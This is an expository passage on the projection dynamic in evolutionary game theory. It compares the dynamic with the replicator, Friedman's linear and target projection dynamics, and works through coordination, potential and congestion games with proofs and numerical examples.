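The first part is the motion. The second is the closest vector to the actual payoffs under which (0.5, 0.5, 0) would be a Nash equilibrium, because strategies 1 and 2 have equal payoffs and strategy 3 has a lower one. So the length of the motion vector is the distance from the current payoffs to the nearest payoffs that would keep everybody where they are. The motion is zero exactly when the state is a Nash equilibrium.

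The split also gives the second general property of the dynamic, *positive correlation*: whenever the state moves, the speeds and the payoffs have a positive product. Write V for the motion and r for the other part. Since V'r = 0,

V'F = V'(V + r) = V'V,

which is the sum of the squared speeds. In the example, 4 × 3/2 − 1 × 3/2 = 4.5, and the squared speeds 9/4 and 9/4 also add up to 4.5.

Positive correlation means that the population's average payoff would rise if payoffs stayed fixed at their current values. The actual average can fall, because payoffs shift as people switch strategies. In a Hawk–Dove population that starts with only Doves, everyone earns 1 at first and ½ at the even split where the population ends, although the correlation is positive all the way. A better-paid strategy can also lose share while a worse-paid one does not. With payoffs (4, 1, 0) on the edge where strategy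 3 is unused, strategy 2 loses share at speed 3/2, while strategy 3, which pays less, stays at zero because its share cannot fall further. So the interior rule, under which the difference between two strategies' shares changes at a speed equal to the difference between their payoffs, breaks down on the boundary.

### One condition, several kinds of equilibrium

The variational inequality (y − x)'F(x) ≤ 0 applies beyond Nash equilibrium in populations. Sorin and Wan (2015), in *Finite Composite Games*, list several equivalent forms: the payoff vector lies in the normal cone at x, its projection onto the tangent cone is zero, and x is the nearest state to the point reached by adding the payoff vector to x. They apply these forms to large populations, to players who can divide a stock between options, and to players who must commit to one option or randomise.

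In one of their examples, two participants of equal size send traffic from one place to another. The cost of using road 1 equals the share of all traffic on it, and the cost of using road 2 is always 1. If the participants are crowds of independent drivers, everybody ends up on road 1. If they are firms that direct fleets, each firm considers how its own vehicles delay one another and sends only two-thirds of them down road 1.

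One equation covers both cases. For the crowds, F lists the payoffs of individual drivers. For the firms, it lists how a firm's total payoff changes when the firm sends slightly more traffic down each road. The rest points of the projection dynamic are the equilibria in both cases, so modellers can switch between crowds and firms without proving the equivalence again.

### Each starting point has one future

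Standard theorems on differential equations assume that speeds vary continuously with the state, but under the projection dynamic they can jump at the boundary. With payoffs of (4, 1, 2), the speeds at (0.5, 0.5, 0) on the edge are (3/2, −3/2, 0). Just inside the triangle, where strategy 3 has a tiny share, they are (5/3, −4/3, −1/3). Solutions must therefore be allowed to have kinks, so a solution is usually defined as a continuous path that obeys the equation at almost every moment.

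Suppose payoffs are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they never change by more than K times the distance the state moves. Under that definition, every starting point still has exactly one solution for all later times, and two solutions that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(Kt) apart at time t.

The proof that there is only one solution, which Lahkar and Sandholm take from Cojocaru and Jonker (2004), in *Existence of solutions to projected differential equations in Hilbert spaces*, uses Moreau's split again. Write the motion at each state as F minus the normal part r. For two solutions x and y, the squared distance between them changes at the rate

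2(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)) − 2(y − x)'r(y) + 2(y − x)'r(x).

The step from x to y is a feasible direction at x, so (y − x)'r(x) is at most zero. The step from y to x is feasible at y, so −(y − x)'r(y) is also at most zero. The boundary corrections therefore never push two solutions apart. The squared distance between the solutions grows at a rate of at most 2K times its current value, which gives the exponential bound. Under this bound, two solutions that start at the same point stay equal from then on.

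The bound guarantees that a small error in the starting shares causes only a small error later, but it gives no information about stability. In the Hawk–Dove game, the gap between two solutions shrinks by a factor of e in one unit of time, while the bound, with K = √5, would let it grow more than ninefold.

Aubin and Cellina use a different argument in their 1984 book to prove that a solution exists. At each boundary state, they replace the single list of speeds with the set of all speeds that occur arbitrarily nearby and all their mixtures. On the edge with payoffs (4, 1, 2), this set is the segment between (3/2, −3/2, 0) and (5/3, −4/3, −1/3). A general theorem then yields a path that stays inside the state space and always moves at a speed from the set. The projection (3/2, −3/2, 0) is the only point on the segment that does not push strategy 3 below zero, so the path must follow it and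 therefore solves the original equation.

### Solutions that merge, and solutions that return

The dynamic can't be run backwards, because populations that start in different states can reach the same state. With the payoffs still at (4, 1, 2), a population that starts at (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) moves at (5/3, −4/3, −1/3). Another that starts at (0.45, 0.55, 0) moves at (3/2, −3/2, 0). At time 0.3 both are at (0.9, 0.1, 0), and from then on they are identical. By time 0.37 everyone in both populations uses strategy 1.

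Under the projection dynamic, someone who observes the state (0.9, 0.1, 0) cannot tell whether strategy 3 has just died out or was never used. Under the replicator dynamic, whose speeds vary smoothly, two different solutions can approach each other but never meet, so in principle the current state determines the whole past.

The boundary isn't a trap, however. An unused strategy comes back as soon as its payoff rises above the average of the strategies in use. Take a version of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which a winner gains 2, a loser loses 3 and ties pay nothing, and start with everybody playing Rock. Paper pays 2, Rock 0 and Scissors −3, so Paper grows and Scissors stays out. Let p be Paper's share while the population moves along this edge. The payoffs are then

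Rock: −3p, Paper: 2 − 2p, Scissors: 5p − 3.

The average payoff of Rock and Paper is 1 − 2.5p, where p is Paper's share, and Scissors has a higher payoff than this once p exceeds 8/15. Sandholm and colleagues find the same exit point in a larger game that contains this one. Paper's share grows at rate 1 + p/2, so it reaches 8/15 after about 0.47 units of time. Scissors already has a higher payoff than Rock when p passes 3/8, but as on the edge in the table, an unused strategy doesn't enter just by beating the worst strategy in use.

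At the exit point Scissors earns the average payoff, so its share starts growing at zero speed and the path has no kink. Kinks appear when a solution reaches the boundary, because a share that was falling at a positive speed has to stop at once. Lahkar and Sandholm find that in this game every solution that starts away from the equilibrium ends up on the same closed loop, which runs partly through the interior and partly along the edges.

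### Friedman's rule: extinct strategies stay extinct

The edge rule is a modelling choice, and economists and transport researchers have tried others. The linear dynamic, which Friedman developed with Jack Hirshleifer and presented in *Evolutionary Games in Economics* (1991), differs from the projection dynamic only on the boundary. Under the linear dynamic, the share of each strategy in use changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff of the strategies in use, and every unused strategy stays at zero. Lahkar and Sandholm show that the two rules coincide at a boundary state exactly when no unused strategy has a payoff above that average.

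Friedman's reason for the ban was that people who learn by imitation or simple statistical inference cannot rediscover a strategy that has vanished, although he allowed that more flexible learning might bring one back. He also noted that lifting the ban would make rest points and Nash equilibria coincide. Under the ban, every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, but so is every pure state.

He argued that the ban does not affect whether a state is stable, because a small general disturbance brings every strategy back into use anyway. That is a fair point about stability. In the Rock–Paper–Scissors game above, the all-Paper state is unstable under either rule, because a few players of Scissors are enough to upset it. But the ban changes where undisturbed solutions end up. Under Friedman's rule, a population that loses Scissors moves along the edge to all Paper and stays there, although Scissors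 would earn 2 and Paper earns 0.

If unused strategies cannot return, the model also no longer depends continuously on the starting point. In the Hawk–Dove game, a population with no Hawks stays that way, while one that starts with a single Hawk in a million has a Hawk share of 0.32 after one unit of time. The replicator dynamic also keeps unused strategies at zero but avoids this jump, because rare strategies grow slowly at first.

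Friedman proved that, for a large class of dynamics including his own, every asymptotically stable state is a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. He also showed that regular evolutionarily stable states are asymptotically stable under the linear dynamic. A state x* is an *evolutionarily stable state* (ESS) if it earns more than y against every nearby state y, that is, if (y − x*)'F(y) is negative. An ESS is regular if every unused strategy pays strictly less than those in use and payoffs among the strategies in use meet a slightly stronger version of the ESS condition. Friedman suspected that the result holds without regularity but could not prove it for boundary states.

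### The target projection dynamic: smooth, but sensitive to units

Transport researchers took another route to smooth out the edges. In 1994 Terry Friesz and colleagues proposed, as a model of how drivers adjust from day to day, the rule that game theorists now call the *target projection dynamic*:

dx/dt = P(x + F(x)) − x,

where P(v) is the state closest to v. The rule first adds the whole payoff vector to the current state, which usually gives a point outside the state space. It then finds the nearest genuine state, which is the target, and moves the population towards the target at a speed equal to the remaining distance.

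The table compares the rules. In its last row the payoffs are a tenth of those in the row above.

| State | Payoffs | Projection dynamic | Friedman's rule | Target projection dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (4, 1, 3) | (1.33, −1.67, 0.33) | (1.5, −1.5, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 4, 5) | (−2.33, 0.67, 1.67) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | (−0.23, 0.07, 0.17) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.23, 0.07, 0.17) |

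With small payoffs, the target projection dynamic and the projection dynamic agree in this example. With large payoffs, the first step overshoots so far that the target is the pure state of the best-paid strategy. Dividing all payoffs by ten makes the projection dynamic ten times slower but leaves its path unchanged. Under the target projection dynamic it changes the path, so the predicted path depends on whether a modeller measures travel time in minutes or hours. Sorin and Wan state that, in general, the target projection dynamic turns into the projection dynamic if one multiplies the payoffs by δ, divides the resulting speed by δ and lets δ go to zero.

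In exchange, the target projection dynamic has no discontinuities. The nearest state P(v) varies continuously with v, so the speeds vary continuously with the state, and standard theorems guarantee unique solutions that never merge. The target's shares are never negative, so a strategy's share can't fall at a rate greater than the share itself. Its share at time t is therefore at least e^(−t) times its initial share, and a strategy that starts in use never reaches zero. Unused strategies can still come into use, as they do in the table. The rest points are again exactly the Nash equilibria, because x is an equilibrium exactly when P(x + F(x)) = x, as shown above. Positive correlation also holds.

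Tsakas and Voorneveld (2009), in *The target projection dynamic*, explain the rule as the behaviour of people who maximise their current payoff minus a penalty for departing from the status quo. Each person picks the mixture of strategies y that maximises y'F(x) − ½|y − x|², where |y − x| is the distance between the mixture and the current population state x. Lahkar and Sandholm object that a member of a large population has no clear reason to care how far their own mixture is from everybody else's behaviour. The explanation fits better if x is one player's own past mixture, and Tsakas and Voorneveld present the dynamic as a model of learning in ordinary games. It avoids the unbounded switching rates of the insecurity explanation for the projection dynamic, but it assumes that people choose mixtures instead of single strategies.

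*Stability for Equilibrium Problems* (Pappalardo and Passacantando, 2002) shows that under the projection dynamic, the distance to an equilibrium x* never rises, from any start, exactly when (x − x*)'F(x) ≤ 0 at every state x. This condition doesn't guarantee the same under the target projection dynamic. The paper's counterexample has two non-negative quantities, an equilibrium at (0, 0), and a semicircle ending at the equilibrium, on which payoffs push the state at right angles to the line to the equilibrium. At those points the projection dynamic keeps the distance constant. The target projection dynamic takes a longer step, which near the equilibrium runs past the boundary. Moving the end of that step back to the boundary removes much of the motion towards the axis but leaves the motion along it, so the state moves away from the equilibrium. The condition therefore can't be used to prove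 stability by showing that distance never rises, though an equilibrium can be stable even if solutions sometimes move away from it for a while.

Pappalardo and Passacantando prove that both dynamics return to the equilibrium at an exponential rate if payoffs near it counteract any change of state strongly enough (that is, if the matrix of payoff derivatives at the equilibrium is negative definite). Their result for the target projection dynamic also assumes that the payoffs are multiplied by a sufficiently small factor in the first step.

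At an interior equilibrium, where every strategy is used, that extra condition is unnecessary. All strategies earn the same payoff there, so at nearby states the payoffs are almost equal, the target lies inside the state space, and the formula P(x + F(x)) − x reduces to each payoff minus the unweighted average. The two dynamics are then the same equation near the equilibrium, so it is locally stable under one exactly when it is locally stable under the other. An earlier version of *The target projection dynamic* also notes that the two dynamics coincide in a subset of cases.

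## Coordination games: pure equilibria reached in finite time

In a coordination game, a strategy's payoff advantage over the other grows as more people use it, whereas in Hawk–Dove it shrinks and the population settles at a mixture. Suppose people choose between two messaging apps, with shares x₁ and x₂ using each. Each app's payoff is proportional to its share, and the second is twice as useful as the first at equal shares, so the payoffs are F = (x₁, 2x₂). There are three Nash equilibria: everyone on the first app, everyone on the second, and the mixture (2/3, 1/3), where both apps have a payoff of 2/3.

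With two strategies, each share moves at half the payoff gap, which here is x₁ − 2(1 − x₁) = 3x₁ − 2. So

dx₁/dt = (3x₁ − 2)/2, and x₁(t) = 2/3 + (x₁(0) − 2/3)e^(3t/2).

The exponent is positive, whereas in Hawk–Dove it was negative. Any distance from the mixture grows about 4.5-fold per unit of time, so the mixture is a rest point but not Lyapunov stable.

If x₁ starts at 0.7, it is 1/30 from the mixed equilibrium, and this distance must grow tenfold before everyone uses the first app. That takes (ln 10)/1.5 ≈ 1.54 units of time. If x₁ starts at 0.6, the distance is 1/15 and must also grow tenfold before everyone uses the second app, so it takes the same time.

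The replicator dynamic moves the share in the same direction, at the rate x₁x₂(3x₁ − 2). Starting from 0.7, the share is only 0.75 at t = 1.54. It reaches 0.99 at t = 6.6 and 0.999 at t = 9.0, but it never reaches one, because the second app loses its last users more and more slowly. Under the projection dynamic, by contrast, the second app loses share fastest just before it disappears.

### Why every strict equilibrium is stable

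The same argument works with more than two strategies. If everyone using strategy k is a strict equilibrium, then because payoffs vary continuously, there are a small ε > 0 and a d > 0 such that k earns at least d more than any other strategy whenever x_k ≥ 1 − ε.

Consider such a state, with some people still on other strategies. By the boundary rule, k's speed is its payoff minus the average payoff of a group of m strategies. The group contains every strategy in use, so it includes k and at least one other. Therefore

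dx_k/dt = (1/m) × (sum of F_k − F_j over the others in the group) ≥ (m − 1)d/m ≥ d/2.

The share x_k of strategy k grows at a rate of at least d/2 until it reaches one, where the state is a Nash equilibrium and no longer changes. Since x_k never falls, the population cannot leave the region x_k ≥ 1 − ε, and the same holds for every smaller ε, so the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable. Every solution that starts in this region reaches the equilibrium within 2(1 − x_k(0))/d units of time. Every strict equilibrium is therefore locally asymptotically stable under the projection dynamic.

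In the app game, the first app's payoff is at least 0.7 higher than the second's when at least 90% of users have the first app. Starting from exactly 90%, the upper bound on the time until everyone uses the first app is 0.29, and the true time is 0.24.

A pure equilibrium that is not strict may be unstable, or stable but not reached in finite time. With payoffs (x₂, 0), everyone using strategy 1 is a Nash equilibrium, but both strategies have payoff zero there. Strategy 2's share shrinks as e^(−t/2), so the equilibrium is stable but the population never reaches it. With payoffs (0, x₂), the same state is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable because strategy 2's share grows as e^(t/2).

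### A losing strategy that gains for a while

The proof guarantees that the best strategy's share grows, but not that every other share shrinks. For example, if the payoffs stay close to (1, 0.9, −10) and the shares start at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the unweighted average payoff is about −2.7. Strategy 1 then gains share at a speed of about 3.7 and strategy 2 at about 3.6, while strategy 3 loses share at about 7.3.

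Strategy 3 is empty after 0.007 units of time, by which point strategy 2 has grown from 5% to about 7.5%. Strategy 3 then drops out of the average, which jumps to 0.95. Strategy 2 is now below average and loses share at speed 0.05, reaching zero at about t = 1.5. If strategy 3 had never existed and its users had started on strategy 1, strategy 2 would have reached zero by t = 1. A very bad third strategy can therefore delay the disappearance of a mediocre one, because some of its users switch to the mediocre one.

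Sandholm's theorem on strict equilibria, with its function L, allows for such detours. It requires the correlation between speeds and payoffs to stay above some fixed positive number, a condition called *strong positive correlation*. For the projection dynamic, that correlation equals the length of the motion vector divided by the length of the vector of payoffs measured from their plain average. In the interior the two vectors are identical, so the correlation is exactly one. On the boundary it can be tiny. In the example, it drops to 0.008 once strategy 3 is gone, because the payoff of −10 still counts in the correlation but no longer affects the motion.

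Near a strict equilibrium, x_k alone changes at a rate of at least d/2, so the velocity vector has at least that length. Since payoffs are also bounded, the projection dynamic satisfies strong positive correlation near every strict equilibrium.

The theorem as stated still does not apply, because it assumes that the speeds are Lipschitz continuous in the state. Sandholm uses this assumption to guarantee unique solutions that remain in the state space, which the projection dynamic has for other reasons. The rest of the argument only requires L to fall at almost every moment, so it carries over. The direct proof is shorter and, unlike the theorem, shows that the equilibrium strategy never loses users on the way and that the population arrives in finite time. Under a Lipschitz dynamic, the population can't arrive in finite time, because its path would meet the solution that stays at the equilibrium,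 and distinct solutions never meet.

A similar difference appears when a few players learn in discrete rounds. Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*, study players who keep a running score for each action and turn the scores into choice probabilities. If the players use the probabilities closest to their scores, then from suitable starting scores, play reaches a strict equilibrium in a finite number of rounds with probability as near to one as desired. If they make the probabilities proportional to exponentials of the scores, the discrete relative of the replicator dynamic, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks only at a geometric rate. Both results hold even when players see only the payoffs of the actions they took.

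The closest-point version takes the same steps as the projection dynamic as long as every action has positive probability. Once an action's probability reaches zero, the two differ because only the closest-point version keeps track of the unused action's score. That score can fall further behind the others, and it must recover before anyone uses the action again.

### Three apps and seven equilibria

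Adding a third app three times as good as the first gives F = (x₁, 2x₂, 3x₃), an example from Lahkar and Sandholm. This game has seven Nash equilibria, because each non-empty set of apps has one mixture at which all the apps in it have the same payoff, and unused apps have a payoff of zero. Lahkar and Sandholm report that every solution reaches one of the seven in finite time, and that almost all solutions end at one of the three pure states, which are strict equilibria.

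| Equilibrium | Everyone's payoff | Starting states that end there: projection | Starting states that end there: replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 11.7% | 12.9% |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 33.2% | 33.9% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 55.1% | 53.2% |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 | a curve | a line |
| (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 | a curve | a line |
| (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 6/5 | a curve | a line |
| (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 6/11 | itself only | itself only |

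The percentages are shares of the triangle's area. They come from solving the equations, which is easy here because the projection dynamic is linear inside the triangle.

A typical solution moves away from the central equilibrium, speeds up, reaches an edge and follows it to a corner. An app that loses its last user never regains any in this game, because an empty app has a payoff of zero and the apps in use always have a positive average payoff. Each edge is therefore a two-app game, and the edge between the first two apps is the game solved at the start of this section.

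At the starting state (0.61, 0.29, 0.10), the payoffs are 0.61, 0.58 and 0.30, so the first app grows fastest, at 0.113 against 0.083 for the second. But each new user adds twice as much to the second app's payoff as to the first's, which lets the second app's payoff overtake. When the third app empties, at t = 0.33, the state is (0.662, 0.338, 0), and the first app's share is just below the 2/3 it needs to keep growing. Everyone has left the first app by about t = 3.7. From (0.65, 0.25, 0.10), the third app empties when x₁ = 0.73, and everyone is on the first app by about t = 1.5.

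Under the replicator dynamic, the population that starts at (0.61, 0.29, 0.10) ends up on the first app. The ratio of any two apps' payoffs, such as x₁/(2x₂), grows at a percentage rate equal to the difference between those payoffs, so whichever app pays best at the start keeps its lead and wins. The borders between the three regions are straight lines along which two apps pay the same. Under the projection dynamic, two apps that pay the same gain users at the same speed, which tips the population towards the better app. The borders therefore bend towards the worse app, and the best app's region is larger than under the replicator dynamic by about two percentage points of the triangle.

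### Potential games

The app games are potential games. A population game is a *potential game* if there is a function f of the state, called the potential, such that the payoff difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ always equals the slope of f in the direction that moves people from j to i. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (2026) gives an equivalent definition. If you add up payoffs times changes in shares along any path through the state space, the total is the change in f from start to end.

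For the three apps, the potential is f = ½(x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²), whose slope in each share is that app's payoff. This f is half the population's average payoff, as in any game where two people who meet always receive equal payoffs. In other potential games, f and the average payoff can move in opposite directions. Every two-strategy game has a potential, obtained by adding up the payoff gap from one end of the segment to the current state. For the earlier Hawk–Dove game, f = x_H − x_H², which peaks at the even split, although people earn twice as much when all are Doves as they do there. Congestion games, such as the commuters' choice of route, are also potential games.

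The Nash equilibria of a potential game are the states that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum of f. If f is concave, they are exactly its maximisers. The app game's f is convex, so its equilibria are of several kinds. The three corners are local maxima, and the central equilibrium is the lowest point of the triangle. Each equilibrium that mixes two apps is a saddle, the lowest point along its edge but higher than the states just inside the triangle.

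Lahkar and Sandholm prove that in any potential game every solution of the projection dynamic converges to a connected set of Nash equilibria. The proof starts from the identity behind positive correlation, V'F = V'V, where V is the motion. Since f rises along a solution at the rate V'F,

df/dt = V₁² + … + Vₙ².

The potential therefore rises whenever the state moves, and it stops rising only at a Nash equilibrium.

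We still have to rule out a solution that keeps moving while the potential f levels off. The state space is bounded, so a solution must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to some state y. Since f rises towards a limit along the solution, f(y) must equal that limit. A second solution that starts at y stays close to the first for a while each time the first passes near y, because there is a bound on how fast two solutions can separate. So f stays at the limit along the second solution. But f would rise if the second solution moved, so it does not move, and y is a Nash equilibrium. The set of all such states y is connected, because the first solution is a continuous path.

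If the equilibria are isolated points, as in the app game, a connected set of them is a single point and the solution converges to it. In games with a continuum of equilibria, the theorem does not rule out a solution that approaches the set but drifts along it without settling. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, proved convergence to a single point for the replicator dynamic in congestion games with linear costs and in coordination games on networks. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, proved it for a family of dynamics that includes the projection and replicator dynamics, in almost all potential games with a finite number of players. Their proof relies on the equilibria being isolated, as they are in almost all such games, so it does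 not cover games with a continuum of equilibria.

### The steepest way up

Many dynamics raise the potential f, but the projection dynamic does so most directly. In the interior of the state space, each strategy's share changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average payoff. These rates form the gradient of f, the direction in which f rises most per unit of distance, so solutions cross the contour lines of f at right angles. Sandholm and colleagues point this out and add that the replicator dynamic does the same once distances are measured differently.

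The change of measure comes from Ethan Akin, who built on work in population genetics by Motoo Kimura and Siavash Shahshahani. It replaces each share xᵢ with yᵢ = 2√xᵢ. The squares of the new coordinates add up to 4, so the flat triangle becomes a piece of a sphere of radius 2. This stretches out the region of small shares, so a strategy that grows from 1% to 4% moves from 0.2 to 0.4, the same distance as one that grows from 81% to 100%.

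Checking the claim takes two short calculations. First, move the replicator dynamic to the sphere. Since yᵢ changes 1/√xᵢ times as fast as xᵢ,

dyᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)/√xᵢ = √xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄),

where F̄ is the share-weighted average payoff. Second, find the gradient of the potential on the sphere. Because xᵢ = yᵢ²/4, the slope of f in yᵢ is Fᵢyᵢ/2 = √xᵢFᵢ. This list of slopes partly points away from the centre of the sphere, and removing that part subtracts √xᵢF̄ from each entry. What is left is √xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), the same as before.

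At the state (0.61, 0.29, 0.10) of the app game, the projection dynamic raises the potential by 0.242 per unit of ordinary distance travelled, and the replicator dynamic raises it by 0.228. If distance is measured on Akin's sphere instead, the replicator dynamic raises the potential more per unit, by 0.091 compared with 0.089 for the projection dynamic.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, describe the difference as a cost of motion. Strategy shares move at the speeds z that maximise F₁z₁ + … + Fₙzₙ minus a cost. Setting the cost to half the sum of the squared speeds gives the projection dynamic. Dividing each squared speed by the strategy's share before summing gives the replicator dynamic. Under this second cost, the same change in share has fifty times the cost for a strategy used by 1% of people as for one used by half of them. Dividing by a power p of the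 share gives a family of dynamics, with the projection dynamic at p = 0 and the replicator dynamic at p = 1. Each member climbs the potential by the steepest route under its own cost.

So the two dynamics can climb the same potential from the same state and reach different peaks, as they do from (0.61, 0.29, 0.10).

### Which peak, and how good it is

The convergence theorem guarantees that a population reaches an equilibrium, but not which one, or that it is a good one. A small change to the two-app game shows how much worse the equilibrium reached can be than the best one. If everybody receives a bonus of 2x₁, whichever app they use, the payoffs become 3x₁ for strategy 1 and 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 for strategy 2. This is a version of the Stag Hunt, a standard game in which hunting stag gives a payoff of 3 if one's partner also hunts stag and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always gives 2.

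The bonus leaves the payoff gap at 3x₁ − 2, so the solutions don't change, and two-thirds of starting states still lead to everybody using strategy 2. That was the better equilibrium in the app game, but in the Stag Hunt it is the worse one, with a payoff of 2 instead of 3. The loss can be arbitrarily large. With a bonus of 100x₁, everyone would earn 101 at one equilibrium and 2 at the other, and two-thirds of starting states would still lead to the second.

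Sakos and colleagues give a related example without a bonus, in which the second option is w times as good as the first. The worse equilibrium is strict for every w, so it is always locally stable, and its payoff is 1/w of the better equilibrium's. In a single population, however, it attracts only a share 1/(1 + w) of the starting states, so as w grows, its relative payoff falls but a smaller share of starting states leads to it.

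With one population and two strategies, the projection and replicator dynamics have the same dividing point, so they always reach the same equilibrium from a mixed start. They can differ when two separate groups play against each other. In the Stag Hunt above, each group's stag share rises only if the other group's exceeds 2/3. Under the projection dynamic, both groups end up hunting stag if their stag shares initially add up to more than 4/3, which is true of 22% of starting states, compared with 26% that lead to stag under the replicator dynamic. The replicator figure follows from Panageas and Piliouras, who derive a probability of 0.7364 that a random start leads to the other equilibrium. That equilibrium is *risk-dominant*, meaning its strategy is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to pick either strategy.

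In the two-group version of the app game, the projection dynamic reaches the higher-payoff equilibrium from 78% of starting states, compared with 74% for the replicator dynamic. Sakos and colleagues prove that, in a class of symmetric games with two players and two actions, the projection dynamic reaches the higher-payoff equilibrium from a larger share of starting states than the replicator dynamic exactly when that equilibrium is also risk-dominant.

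## Commuters choosing routes: when the equilibrium attracts from everywhere

In the app games, each new user makes an app more attractive, so a population can settle at any of several equilibria. On a road, each new driver instead makes the trip slower. In Nagurney and Zhang's 1997 model of this setting, a fixed number of drivers travel from an origin to a destination, and each chooses among routes whose travel costs depend on the traffic.

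In 1952 John Wardrop, a British transport researcher, stated the condition that commuters' route choices should satisfy. As Nagurney words it in a lecture, the journey times on all routes in use are equal, and less than a single vehicle would experience on any unused route. If we relax "less than" to "no more than", this condition defines a *Wardrop equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium of the population game whose payoffs are the negatives of the journey times.

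### Three routes

Suppose the travel times on three routes are 1 + 2x₁, 2 + x₂ and 4. The first route is the shortest but clogs quickly, while the third is long and never clogs. With nobody on route 3, the first two travel times are equal when 1 + 2x₁ = 3 − x₁, so x₁ = 2/3. The equilibrium is (2/3, 1/3, 0), where everybody's trip takes 7/3.

If everybody starts on route 3, the costs of routes 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 4. Both empty routes cost less than the three-route average of 7/3, so the average includes them, and the shares initially change at rates (4/3, 1/3, −5/3).

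As long as anyone uses route 3, its share falls at speed (5 − 2x₁ − x₂)/3, which is never below 1. Route 3 therefore empties within one unit of time from any starting state. From the all-on-route-3 start it empties at about t = 0.73, in the state (0.653, 0.347, 0). Nobody returns to it, because the average cost of the other two routes is never above 2.5. From then on,

dx₁/dt = ½[(2 + x₂) − (1 + 2x₁)] = 1 − 1.5x₁,

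so the distance of x₁ from 2/3 shrinks as e^(−1.5t). Every solution reaches the edge where route 3 is empty and then closes in on the equilibrium.

This direct calculation works because the costs are linear and one route is always a poor choice. A proof for other networks must use a property that congested roads share.

### Contractive games

Suppose a tenth of the commuters move from route 2 to route 1. Route 1 becomes 0.2 more expensive and route 2 becomes 0.1 cheaper, so the switch makes the new choice worse relative to the old one. A game is *contractive* if this happens with every switch, including switches among many strategies at once. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call the property "self-defeating externalities". In a formula, a game is contractive if

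(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y,

and *strictly contractive* if the left side is negative whenever x and y differ. The formula multiplies each strategy's change in share by its change in payoff and adds up the products.

For the three routes, write z = y − x for the changes in shares. The sum is −(2z₁² + z₂²), which is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are both zero. Then z₃ is zero too, because the changes add up to zero. The game is therefore strictly contractive even though route 3 never gets congested.

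If a share s of the population switches strategy, the sum is −2s² in the Hawk–Dove game, which is therefore strictly contractive, and +3s² in the two-app game, which is not contractive. Hofbauer and Sandholm also show that a game is strictly contractive when people meet at random in pairs and the game has an evolutionarily stable state in the interior.

Routes in a real network share roads. In the general model that Lahkar and Sandholm describe, the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its links, and the delay on each link depends on the total traffic on that link. When commuters switch routes, the sum in the definition of a contractive game equals minus the total, over all links, of the change in traffic times the change in delay. If more traffic never shortens the delay on a link, none of these products is negative, so every such game is contractive.

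### The squared-distance proof

Let x* be a Nash equilibrium of a contractive game, and let L = |x − x*|² be the sum of the squared differences between current and equilibrium shares. Moreau's split writes the motion as V = F(x) − r, where r lies in the normal cone at x. Then

dL/dt = 2(x − x*)'V = 2(x − x*)'(F(x) − F(x*)) + 2(x − x*)'F(x*) + 2(x* − x)'r.

None of the three terms on the right can be positive.

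- (x − x*)'(F(x) − F(x*)) ≤ 0 because the game is contractive.
- (x − x*)'F(x*) ≤ 0 because x* is a Nash equilibrium.
- (x* − x)'r ≤ 0 because the step from x to x* is a feasible direction at x and r lies in the normal cone there.

The distance to x* therefore never rises, and x* is Lyapunov stable. Lahkar and Sandholm give this argument in a slightly more compressed form.

When everybody is on route 3, the three products are −1, −5/3 and 0. The first comes from congestion and the second from the extra cost of route 3 at equilibrium. The third is the boundary correction, which is nonzero only if the equilibrium uses a strategy that is empty now and not yet worth taking up.

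If the game is strictly contractive, the first term is negative at every state except x*, so the distance falls strictly away from x*. It also converges to zero. Because payoffs vary continuously, the first term stays below some fixed negative number outside any small ball around x*. A solution that never entered the ball would eventually have a negative squared distance, which is impossible. So every solution enters every ball around x*, and it cannot leave again because the distance never rises. The equilibrium of a strictly contractive game is therefore globally asymptotically stable under the projection dynamic.

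The proof compares each state only with x*, not with every other state. Zhang and Nagurney state their 1995 results under this weaker condition, and give local versions for games that meet it only near x*. They also show that if (x − x*)'(F(x) − F(x*)) is at most −η|x − x*|² for some positive η, the distance to x* shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt). For the three routes, η is about 0.42. The actual rate near the end is 1.5. The bound is lower because it also covers states in which route 3 is still in use.

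Strict contraction alone doesn't guarantee such a rate. For example, two roads might have costs 2 + (x₁ − ½)³ and 2 + (x₂ − ½)³, which hardly differ near an even split. The distance d of x₁ from one half then obeys dd/dt = −d³. If everybody starts on one road, d takes 198 units of time to fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

Lahkar and Sandholm find that the speed of motion also never rises at interior states of a contractive game with smooth payoffs. An observer can check this without knowing where the equilibrium is. The formula used to prove that solutions are unique extends the result to the boundary. It bounds the growth rate of the squared distance between any two solutions x and y by 2(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)), which is at most zero in a contractive game, so two solutions never move apart. Applying this to a solution and the same solution a moment later shows that the speed cannot rise. In the three-route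 example, the speed starts at 2.16, falls to 1.37 just before route 3 empties, and drops to 0.03 just after.

Positive correlation is enough for convergence in potential games, but Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a dynamic that satisfies it and still fails to converge in some contractive games. In contractive games, moving along the payoff vector never takes the population further from equilibrium, but moving in a direction that only makes an acute angle with it can. The projection dynamic follows the payoff vector except for the boundary correction, so ordinary distance to equilibrium is the right thing to measure.

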